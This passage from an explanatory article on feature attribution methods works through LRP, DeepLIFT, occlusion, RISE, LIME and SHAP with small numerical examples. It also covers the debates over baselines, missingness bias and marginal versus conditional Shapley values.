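- Another compares rates of change. If one model's output always rises at least as fast with one feature as another model's output does with another feature, the first feature must receive at least as much credit per unit of change.
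- The last specifies how to divide a product of powers. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a zero baseline, x₁ must receive 100/101 of the output. The Shapley value would give each feature half.

These theorems settle the mathematical question, but people can still disagree about the axioms. Someone who thinks the two factors in x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ deserve equal credit has no reason to accept the last set of axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn thought a single best attribution method was unlikely to exist, since cost-sharing theorists had already shown that no method has every desirable property.

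### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which splits the score layer by layer on the way back to the pixels, needs no path through the space of inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, called each neuron's share its "relevance" and required every layer to hold the same total, a property called conservation:

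f(x) = total relevance of the last hidden layer = … = total relevance of the pixels

Conservation alone allows some poor explanations. For example, it permits a rule that gives every input the same sign as the prediction, including the inputs that counted against it. Bach and colleagues therefore presented LRP as a set of constraints that several algorithms could satisfy. In their basic rule, a neuron k returns its relevance Rₖ to each neuron i below it in proportion to what i sent up, which is i's activation aᵢ multiplied by the weight wᵢₖ:

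Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron with relevance 1 receives contributions of 6 and −5.99, their sum is 0.01 and the rule assigns them relevances of 600 and −599. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small number ε, with the same sign as the sum, to the denominator. With ε = 1, the rule assigns about 5.94 and −5.93. These add up to only about 0.01, so most of the neuron's relevance disappears.

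The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. Let z⁺ be the positive contributions and z⁻ the negative ones:

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × (α × zᵢₖ⁺ / Σₕ zₕₖ⁺ − β × zᵢₖ⁻ / Σₕ zₕₖ⁻), where α − β = 1

For example, suppose that a neuron receives activations of 3 and 1 through weights of 2 and −2. The contributions are 6 and −2, so the neuron outputs 4. If its relevance is also 4, the rules divide it as follows:

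| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Epsilon, with ε = 1 | 4.8 | −1.6 | 3.2 |
| Alpha-beta, with α = 1 and β = 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Alpha-beta, with α = 2 and β = 1 | 8 | −4 | 4 |

People often mix the rules within one network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of microscope images of tissue, used the epsilon rule with ε = 1 for the fully connected layer and an alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers.

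### Deep Taylor decomposition

In 2017, Montavon and colleagues proposed deep Taylor decomposition as a theoretical basis for choosing one LRP rule over another. A first-order Taylor expansion estimates a function's value from its value and gradient at a nearby point. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) explains that deep Taylor decomposition applies this expansion to each neuron. The method looks for a "root point", a set of activations at which the neuron's relevance would be zero. Each input's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between its activation and its value at the root point.

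The relevance of the neuron in the example is 2a₁ − 2a₂, which is zero wherever the two activations are equal. There are many such points, and each divides the relevance of 4 differently:

- The root point (0, 0) gives 6 and −2, the same as the basic rule.
- The root point (1, 1) gives 4 and 0, the same as the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) derives that rule in this way for ReLU networks.
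- The nearest root point, (2, 2), gives 2 and 2, although the second input lowered the neuron's output.

*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) found that LRP's heatmaps did not distinguish between classes, and called deep Taylor decomposition an inappropriate foundation for the method. A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions, and the gradient is constant within each one. The Taylor expansion is guaranteed to be exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the actual input. Sixt and Landgraf proved in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge the region where the root point may lie.

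They also found a problem with every way of choosing root points. If the root points stay fixed when the activations change slightly, the method reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and its root point. This is close to gradient times input, although the theory was meant to provide something more stable than the gradient. If the root points move with the activations, how fast they move affects the result. The theory hardly restricts that speed, so a suitable choice can justify any heatmap.

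Sixt and Landgraf tested the usual rules on 1,000 random inputs to a small, untrained network with three layers. Every rule produced some root points outside the input's region. Some root points gave the same network output as the input, so they couldn't explain that output. One small network is enough to disprove a general guarantee, and larger networks usually have many more regions. But the results don't show that LRP's heatmaps are wrong. Bach and colleagues had defined LRP without relying on a Taylor expansion, so experiments can still test its rules.

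### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje published in 2017, also works backwards through the layers, but it measures every activation as a difference from its value on a reference, its term for the baseline. It runs the network on both the input and the reference. For each ReLU, its Rescale rule replaces the gradient with the change in the ReLU's output between the two runs, divided by the change in its input. DeepLIFT multiplies these ratios and the weights together on the way back, as backpropagation does with gradients, then multiplies the result by the feature's difference from its reference value.

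In the saturation example, with a reference of 0, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output goes from 1 to 0. The ratio of the output's change to the input's change is −1/−2 = 1/2. The subtractions before and after the ReLU each have a slope of −1, so the attribution is −1 × 1/2 × −1 × 2 = 1, the same as with integrated gradients. LRP's epsilon rule gives x a score of 0 because the ReLU outputs 0 at x = 2, so no relevance passes through it.

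DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, but it violates implementation invariance, and so does LRP. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrated this with two networks that give the same output for every input:

- Network A: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- Network B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both output 1. With a zero baseline, the attributions to x₁ and x₂ are:

| Method | Network A | Network B |
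|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, basic rule | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Gradient times input | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |

DeepLIFT's attributions differ because it uses one average slope for each ReLU, and those slopes depend on where the network subtracts the 1. Sundararajan and colleagues considered this a defect because training can produce either arrangement by chance. However, someone who wants to know how a particular network computes its output might accept the difference.

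### When the methods agree

Ancona and colleagues showed that some of these methods are equivalent in certain networks. Sarpong and Commey report that LRP's epsilon rule equals gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases (constants added to neurons' inputs). Wang and colleagues add that the equivalence holds up to a scaling factor and ignores the effect of ε.

This happens because two terms cancel in each layer. Suppose that the relevance of an active neuron k is its activation aₖ multiplied by its gradient cₖ, as is true of the output neuron, whose gradient is 1. Without a bias, aₖ equals Σₕ aₕwₕₖ, the denominator of the basic rule, so the two cancel and neuron i receives a share of aᵢwᵢₖcₖ from k. Adding up these shares over all the neurons above i gives i's activation multiplied by its own gradient. The same is therefore true in every layer down to the pixels.

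Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline also give the same result in these networks. Scaling an input up from zero never switches a ReLU on or off, so the gradient stays constant along the path from the baseline to the input.

Biases can make LRP and gradient times input disagree. Networks A and B both output 1, and LRP's attributions add up to 1, but those from gradient times input add up to 2. Some versions of LRP include the bias in the denominator. For both networks, these versions give the inputs 3 and −1, matching gradient times input, and assign the remaining −1 of relevance to the bias.

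The equality also fails for the alpha-beta rule, which weights positive and negative contributions differently, and for activation functions other than the ReLU. With tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, the epsilon rule in effect uses the ratio of a neuron's output to its input, while the gradient uses the slope. At an input of 2, the ratio is 0.48 and the slope is 0.07. LRP needs additional rules for transformers because they multiply activations by one another.

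DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree in a wider range of cases. Sarpong and Commey note that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule approaches integrated gradients as the difference between input and baseline shrinks. When the difference is larger, the two methods can give different attributions, as they do for network B.

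## What can be learned by removing parts of the input?

Gradients and relevance rules require access to a model's internals. Most removal methods need only its output, so they also work on decision trees or on a model that a company offers over the internet. They hide some features, run the model again and compare the outputs. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 published methods work this way. The methods differ in how they remove features, which output they examine (such as one class's probability or the model's error) and how they turn the results into scores.

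### Occlusion, random masks and learned masks

In a procedure called occlusion, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network predicted "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map responded to the text on the car, but the class probability depended most on the wheel, so the strongest activation did not show which part of the image mattered most to the classification.

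Occlusion requires running the model once for each position of the hidden region. A 64-by-64-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time has 441 positions in a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. Because occlusion hides only one region at a time, it misses objects when each of them could produce the prediction alone.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hid many regions at once. Their method draws a grid of 7 by 7 cells and keeps each cell with probability 1/2. It enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, which softens the edges, and shifts it by a random number of pixels. Multiplying the photograph by this mask M dims the hidden parts. After N masks, the score of a pixel is:

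S(pixel) = (1 / (N × average of M)) × Σᵢ f(image × Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(pixel)

RISE scores each pixel by estimating the average class probability over random masks that leave the pixel visible. Suppose a photograph has regions A, B and C, and the probability is 1 if A or B is visible and 0 otherwise. Occlusion gives all three regions a score of 0, because hiding any one of them leaves A or B visible. If random masks show each region independently half the time, the probability averages 1 when A or B is visible and 3/4 when C is visible, so RISE ranks A and B first. Because the irrelevant region C still scores 3/4, only the differences between RISE's scores are informative.

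Petsiuk and colleagues used RISE to investigate why the network ResNet-50 had detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map highlighted a black sheep. RISE needed 4,000 masks per photograph for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, and some maps were still noisy.

Searching for a good mask takes fewer runs than averaging over random ones. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, looked for the smallest region whose deletion makes the class probability collapse. Their mask m has a value for each pixel, from 0 (deleted) to 1 (kept), and they minimised:

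λ × Σ (1 − m) + f(image after deletion)

The first term adds a penalty of λ for every deleted pixel. The search takes 300 steps of gradient descent, each with a forward and a backward pass, so it needs the model's gradients.

The first masks relied on quirks of the network. One added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp marks to the sky instead of deleting the pole it was supposed to find. Fong and Vedaldi avoided such masks by learning a coarse 28 by 28 grid of values, penalising abrupt changes and averaging over small random shifts.

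People could check the improved masks by editing the photograph. For "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon, and blurring the spoon lowered the probability more than blurring the jar of sauce did. The training photographs for that class appeared to contain more spoons than jars. For a truck, a rival method highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

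The size of the region depends on λ, which has no obvious correct value. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) replaced the penalty on area with a fixed area. For each area, the method finds the smooth mask that keeps the output highest, then reports the smallest area at which the output reaches a chosen level.

### How LIME works

LIME also hides random parts of the input, but it summarises the results by fitting a simple model to them. Ribeiro and colleagues described these steps:

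1. Divide the input into features that people can recognise. For text these are words, and for images they are superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A list z′ of ones and zeros records which features are present.
2. Make N altered copies of the input by switching off a random number of randomly chosen features. For an image, this means turning superpixels grey.
3. Run the model f on every copy z and record the class probability.
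4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original x, using the kernel π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is a measure of distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear model g that uses at most K features. Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero, selects the features, and least squares then calculates their weights.

The explanation is the linear model that minimises:

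Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The first term is the weighted error of the linear model g. Ω penalizes complexity; here it is infinite if g uses more than K features and zero otherwise. The weights of g are the attributions.

LIME can't express everything a model might use. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no superpixel accounts for the prediction, because the tone covers the whole image. The model may also be too nonlinear for any linear fit to be accurate, even close to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users the fit's error on the altered copies.

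"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested the method on product-review classifiers restricted to using at most ten words per review, so the words behind each prediction were known. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. The test covered only simple models, and the same comparison can't be made for a large network because the correct answer isn't known.

The costs of the methods for one explanation of an image are:

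| Method | Runs of the model | Needs gradients? |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, 64-pixel square, steps of 8 pixels | 441 | No |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 | No |
| Learned mask | 300 forward and 300 backward | Yes |
| LIME, with the setting in its published code | 1,000 | No |

In 2016, one LIME explanation for Google's Inception network took about ten minutes.

### The husky and the wolf

In LIME's best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

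The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the other two misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations. The explanation for the misclassified husky marked the snow.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
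|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cause | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations seem to have helped, but the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without the explanations. The spurious feature was also unusually easy to find, because it filled a visible region of the image and almost half the students had already suspected it.

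### The neighbourhood decides the answer

A linear fit depends on where the samples lie. For example, the gradient of ReLU(x) at x = 1 is 1. If the samples are spread evenly within 0.5 of that input, they all fall where the function is a straight line, and the fitted slope is also 1. If they are spread evenly within 3, they run from −2 to 4, and a third of them fall on the flat part. The least-squares slope, which is the covariance of x and ReLU(x) divided by the variance of x, is then (20/9)/3, or about 0.74. Both slopes are correct, but they describe the function over different ranges.

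The same happens when the features are switched on and off, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's either-or model at (1, 1). The four possible copies, (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), give outputs of 1, 1, 1 and 0. If all four count equally, the linear fit gives each feature a weight of 1/2. If each removal cuts a copy's weight in the fit to a quarter, each feature gets 0.2. As the kernel narrows further, the feature weights approach 0, the same result as removing one feature at a time.

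LIME's explanations can also change between runs because it draws its samples at random. For example, a line fitted to three random samples of ReLU(x) between −2 and 4 has a slope of 0.67 if the samples fall at −2, 1 and 4, but a slope of 1 if they fall at 0.5, 2 and 3. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because the kernel gives distant samples little weight. However, a narrow kernel lets fewer samples influence the fit, which can increase the noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty in fitting LIME explanations that users should not overlook. Drawing more samples reduces the variation, while fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but no more accurate.

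### What counts as "removed"

Few models accept an input with missing parts, so removing a feature means choosing a value to replace it. Users of integrated gradients make the same choice when they set a baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) examines what different baselines imply about a missing feature.

With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives black pixels no credit, because they don't differ from the baseline, even if the network relies heavily on the black shape they form. A white baseline does the same to white pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues proposed using the "farthest image", which differs from the input as much as possible, so no pixel matches its baseline. But this image looks like a harsh photographic negative and still shows the outlines of the objects.

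Zero can be an even worse baseline in a table of medical data. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, repeat Sturmfels and colleagues' warning that zero is a bad baseline for blood sugar because it is not a neutral level. Suppose that a model's risk score is the distance of a patient's blood sugar from a normal level of 90. A patient at 180 and the baseline of 0 both have a risk score of 90. The attribution to blood sugar must equal the difference between the two scores, so it is 0. With a baseline of 90, the attribution is 90.

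Averaging over several replacements avoids dependence on a single one. Covert and colleagues argued that the only way of averaging consistent with the rules of probability is over the values the missing features could have, given those that remain. This conditional expectation is hard to estimate. Hama and colleagues regard the choice of replacement as a policy that depends on the purpose of the study. For example, a doctor who asks what the model would predict if a test result were normal needs a different replacement from one who asks what it would predict without the test.

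### When the model reacts to the patch

A photograph with a grey square in it is an off-manifold input, meaning that it is unlike anything in the training data. Training corrects a model's output only on the kind of input it contains, and elsewhere the output can be almost anything. For example, suppose that two features are always equal in the training data and the model computes:

f = x₁ + 10 × (x₁ − x₂)²

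On every realistic input the second term is 0, so the output is x₁. At (1, 1) the output is 1, but setting x₂ to 0 raises it to 11. Removing x₂ would therefore make it look very important, although the change came from a combination of values that never occurs.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that blacking out parts of an image can bias ResNet-50's predictions, an effect they called missingness bias. When they blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm, the network classified it as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on the pattern of black patches. Over many photographs with half of the patches blacked out, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze" and "carton". Its prediction often changed even when the least relevant patches were removed first.

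The bias affected LIME's explanations. Jain and colleagues used LIME to explain the same predictions with eight different colours filling the hidden regions, then compared the top-ranked regions for every pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions agreed hardly better than randomly chosen ones. Blacking out the regions that LIME had ranked highest also changed the network's answers no faster than blacking out random regions.

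A vision transformer offers another way to remove part of an image, because it processes the image as a set of patch tokens and can run with some left out. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer with patches removed this way mostly kept its original answer or gave a related one. Its LIME explanations no longer depended on a fill colour, since there was none to choose. Removing the regions these explanations ranked highest also changed the answers faster than removing regions chosen at random or by an explanation of another model. This method can remove only whole patches, and it doesn't work with convolutional networks.

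### Comparing the replacements

If a network subtracts the average colour from every image and "black" means an input of 0, blacking out pixels is the same as replacing them with the average colour. An average-coloured patch still has edges, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that a model can base its prediction on the pattern of the patches. Petsiuk and colleagues pointed out that a classifier may mistake an oval region of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon.

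Blurring avoids sharp edges, and Fong and Vedaldi found that it produced fewer artefacts than a constant colour or random noise. But it preserves coarse shapes and colours. Petsiuk and colleagues noted that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so blurring may make an important region look unimportant. They therefore used a constant colour when deleting pixels and started from a blurred image when adding them.

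The most realistic replacement comes from a generative model that fills the gap with plausible content. This keeps the image closer to the training data, but if the hidden region was a dog's ear, the most plausible content given the rest of the photograph is another ear. The prediction then hardly changes, even if the classifier relies on ears. The generative model can also introduce its own artefacts.

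Words are easier to remove than pixels, although the result may still be unnatural. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" produces a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting "film" leaves an ungrammatical one. Deletion also shifts the position of every later word. Replacing the word with a placeholder keeps the positions but adds a string that the model may treat as content. Another option is to leave the word in place and block the model's attention to it.

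*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) compared such options on eight medical data sets, using a vision transformer for images, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for exam questions and XGBoost, a decision-tree method, for tables. The transformer correctly classified one brain scan as "tumor", but changed its prediction to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas, although the tumour was still visible.

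They measured missingness bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the proportions of predicted classes before and after masking, which is 0 if the proportions don't change. If a model classifies 50% of scans as healthy before masking and 90% afterwards, the divergence is 0.37. Part of such a shift can be correct, since some masks hide the tumour. But the shift persisted when they left the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be, unmasked.

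Average-coloured patches and deleted words gave inconsistent results across the data sets. Built-in support for missing values did not reliably help either, and with XGBoost it made the bias worse on two of the three tables. Fine-tuning the models on masked inputs can also help, but it takes a lot of computation. Sridhar and colleagues left the model unchanged and added a small linear correction to its output scores, trained so that the prediction for a masked input matches the prediction for the full one. This often worked as well as fine-tuning or better. On the brain scans, it also improved the explanations from LIME and SHAP, as measured by whether the top-ranked features alone preserved the model's confidence.

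The correction has drawbacks for anyone who wants to explain the original model. It is trained to reproduce the original prediction even when the mask has hidden the evidence for it, so it may understate the effect of actually removing that evidence. The resulting attributions also describe the corrected model, which Sridhar and colleagues intend people to deploy in place of the original.

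## How does SHAP share a prediction among features, and what does it hide about interactions?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) also compares a model's outputs with different features present, but it scores each feature by its Shapley value. This is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features.

A coalition S is a set of features, and the value function v(S) gives the model's output when only those features are present. It equals the baseline prediction when no features are present and the actual prediction when all of them are.

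Lundberg and Lee's example is a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if neither. For a patient with both, adding the fever first raises the score from 0 to 5, and adding the cough then lowers it by 3. If the cough is added first, it raises the score by 5 and the fever lowers it by 3. Averaging over the two orders gives each symptom (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and these add up to the patient's score of 2.

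For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), summed over every coalition S without i

The factor in square brackets is the share of all n! orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

### The axioms behind the formula

For a given value function v, only the Shapley value satisfies four axioms together, and these closely resemble the axioms for integrated gradients. Efficiency is the same as completeness. Symmetry and dummy here concern what a feature adds to each coalition, and additivity is linearity for a sum of two value functions.

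Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from a different set of properties. One of these, consistency, requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before. They concluded that any other method that explains a prediction as a sum of feature scores must violate consistency or produce scores that don't add up to the prediction.

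They also asked 30 people to divide the sickness score between the symptoms, and 52 people to divide $5 among three men whose prize depended on their best individual score. The men had answered five, four and no questions correctly, so their Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. People's most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This is evidence that people find the rule fair, but not that it describes a complicated model well.

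Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues questioned the additivity axiom in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). Without it, the remaining axioms would also allow a rule that gives 0 to features that never affect the output and splits the total equally among the others. For 3a + 2b at a = 1 and b = 4, with a zero baseline, that rule gives each feature 5.5 instead of 3 and 8, which is less informative. But the Shapley value is just as uninformative for a product of two independent features that each average 0. If the features are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 1/2, because knowing only one factor leaves the expected output at 0.

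Kumar and colleagues also gave an example where a large score is a poor guide to action. The model is 2 − (x − 1)², and x has mean 0 and variance 1, so the average output is 0. At x = 1 the output is 2, and x gets the full credit of 2. The output is already at its maximum there, so raising x further would lower it, though a person might conclude the opposite from the score. A later impossibility theorem showed more generally that a feature's contribution can fail to show how the model behaves locally.

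### How programs estimate Shapley values

An exact calculation needs v for every coalition. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions, and 30 features have more than a billion. The oldest shortcut is to average over a random sample of orderings. Each ordering requires about one run of the model per feature, and halving the random error takes about four times as many orderings. Filling in the absent features multiplies the number of runs, because the program has to average over many replacement values.

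KernelSHAP uses regression instead. It records which features each sampled coalition contains, runs the model, and fits a linear function whose weights are the scores. LIME fits its explanations in the same way, but its users choose how quickly a sample's weight falls with distance from the input. Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular choice of weights, without any penalty on complexity, gives the Shapley values. A coalition of k features gets the weight:

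π(k) = (n − 1) / (C(n, k) × k × (n − k))

C(n, k) is the number of coalitions of size k. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features has a weight of 0.1, while a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014, 70 times less. The weight is infinite when no features or all of them are present, which forces the fitted function to match the baseline and actual predictions exactly. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) likewise treats KernelSHAP as a local linear approximation that differs from other such approximations in how it samples and weights the altered inputs.

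In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), Lundberg and Lee compared the regression with sampled orderings. For the same number of runs, regression with a penalty on non-zero weights was much more accurate, both for a decision tree that used all ten of its features and for one that used three out of 100. KernelSHAP can still take a lot of computation. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain images of handwritten digits. Hama and colleagues found that KernelSHAP ranked features best overall on two data sets, but that integrated gradients was nearly as good and much faster.

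TreeSHAP avoids sampling coalitions by using the structure of decision trees. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, describe a version that works leaf by leaf. Suppose that the absent features take their values from a single baseline. A coalition reaches a given leaf only if it contains every feature whose actual value is needed to get there and none whose baseline value is needed. If there are r features of the one kind and m of the other, each of the r features receives this share of the leaf's value:

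(r − 1)! × m! / (r + m)!

Each of the m features gets a negative share by a similar formula. For a tree that outputs 1 only if two features are both 1, the only leaf with a nonzero value has r = 2 and m = 0, so each feature gets 1/2. Adding up a feature's shares across all leaves gives its exact Shapley value for that baseline.

Deep SHAP adapts DeepLIFT to neural networks. It calculates Shapley values for small parts of the network, such as a max-pooling unit, and combines them on a backward pass. The combination is approximate because it treats the network as linear between those parts. Networks A and B, from the comparison of DeepLIFT with integrated gradients, compute the same function. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a zero baseline, the exact Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5, but for network B Deep SHAP gives 2 and −1, as DeepLIFT does.

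| Estimator | Models | Main cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled orderings | Any | One run per feature, per ordering | Too few orderings |
| KernelSHAP | Any | One run per coalition, plus a regression | Too few coalitions |
| TreeSHAP | Decision trees | Passes over the leaves | How it represents absent features |
| Deep SHAP | Neural networks | A backward pass per baseline | Treating the network as linear |

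### What does it mean for a feature to be absent?

The axioms divide up the values of v but don't determine how to calculate them. Two definitions are common:

- **Marginal:** v(S) keeps the features in S fixed and averages the output over values of the other features drawn from the whole data set.
- **Conditional:** v(S) averages the output over the values the other features are likely to have, given those in S.

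Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function, but KernelSHAP approximates it with the marginal one by assuming that features are independent. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only if that assumption is true.

The difference is clear when one feature is an exact copy of another. Suppose a model's output is the feature a, a second feature b always equals a, and both are 1 for the current input and average 0 in the data.

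| Features present | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 |

In the marginal version, b never changes the output, so the scores are (1, 0). In the conditional version, learning that b is 1 also reveals that a is 1. Whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so the scores are (1/2, 1/2), even though the model never uses b.

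Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, considered this a mistake. They distinguished a feature of the real object from the number fed into the program. In the world, a and b may have a common cause, but inside the program only a affects the output. To measure its effect, they argued, one should set a to a value and leave the other inputs at their usual distribution, as in an experiment, which gives the marginal version. They therefore thought that KernelSHAP's approximation was the right calculation, and that attempts to improve it with better conditional estimates were flawed.

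They also explained why the dummy axiom doesn't prevent b from receiving credit. The axiom applies to the value function, not the model. In the conditional column, adding b to an empty coalition raises the value from 0 to 1, so b isn't a dummy there.

Critics of the marginal version object that it runs the model on off-manifold inputs. In the copy example, it combines b = 1 with values of a other than 1. Kumar and colleagues describe a table with x₁, x₂ and a column that always contains their product. Replacing only the product creates rows where that column no longer equals x₁x₂. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, warns that outputs at implausible combinations have little practical relevance and can make the scores misleading when features depend strongly on one another.

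Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the question. They trained a model to predict default on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of value, and replaced up to ten features with their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much more with the marginal ranking. But their model was a logistic regression, which is linear in the log odds, so a feature's marginal score is exactly how much the log odds fall when that feature is set to its average. The marginal ranking was therefore bound to do well on this test.

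Their other experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of the genes plus noise, and fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep only a few features from a correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking, because it credited genes that the model had left out in favour of correlated ones. Researchers who want to know which genes to test next may therefore prefer the conditional ranking. They can get a similar benefit from marginal scores if they use a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes.

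Conditional scores can also reveal that a model relies on a proxy for a feature it doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index wasn't an input, but conditional scores gave it credit because it is correlated with the inputs. This could help an auditor check whether a model indirectly uses a protected characteristic, although ordinary correlation analysis can find such proxies too.

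The conditional version requires a separate distribution for every set of known features, and estimating those distributions means modelling the data as well as the predictor. Its scores also depend on which features appear in the explanation. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, which both average 0 and both equal 1 in the current input. Each gets a score of 1/2. If the explanation also lists C, an exact copy of B, the formula Kumar and colleagues derived gives 2/3 to A and 1/6 each to B and C. A now appears twice as important as B and C together, although the prediction has not changed. If B is a protected characteristic and C a proxy for it, two fairness audits of the same model could report different scores for B, depending on whether they list C.

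One proposed remedy uses causal knowledge to add causes before their effects. In the copy example, if a causes b, this gives all the credit to a. But if b causes a, all the credit goes to b, which the model doesn't read. Kumar and colleagues argued that choosing either of the two value functions causes problems, and concluded that Shapley values don't provide a general solution to measuring feature importance.

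Rozenfeld (2024) concluded in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* that the conditional version is unsound from a causal perspective and that people should prefer the marginal one. For someone debugging a model or contesting its decision, the marginal version has the stronger case, because it never credits an unused input. Its weakness is that it evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs, which matters more for flexible models than for linear ones.

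Users need to check whether their software calculates conditional or marginal values. The original TreeSHAP estimates conditional values from the proportion of training examples that reach each leaf. Kumar and colleagues point out that it can't credit features the trees don't use, because the trees contain no information about them. Janzing and colleagues noted in 2019 that the tree explainer in the SHAP software had switched to marginal values.

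### Different models with the same scores

Shapley values add up to the prediction even when features interact, but they don't show the interaction. Suppose that a and b are both 1, with a baseline of 0. Each of the first three models in this table gives both features a score of 1/2:

| Model | Output with a alone | Output with b alone | Output with both | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
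| Average, (a + b)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | −1 |
| Sickness score | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1, 1 | −8 |

The last column shows how much the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects:

interaction = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅)

A positive interaction means that the features achieve more together than separately, and a negative one often means that they are redundant.

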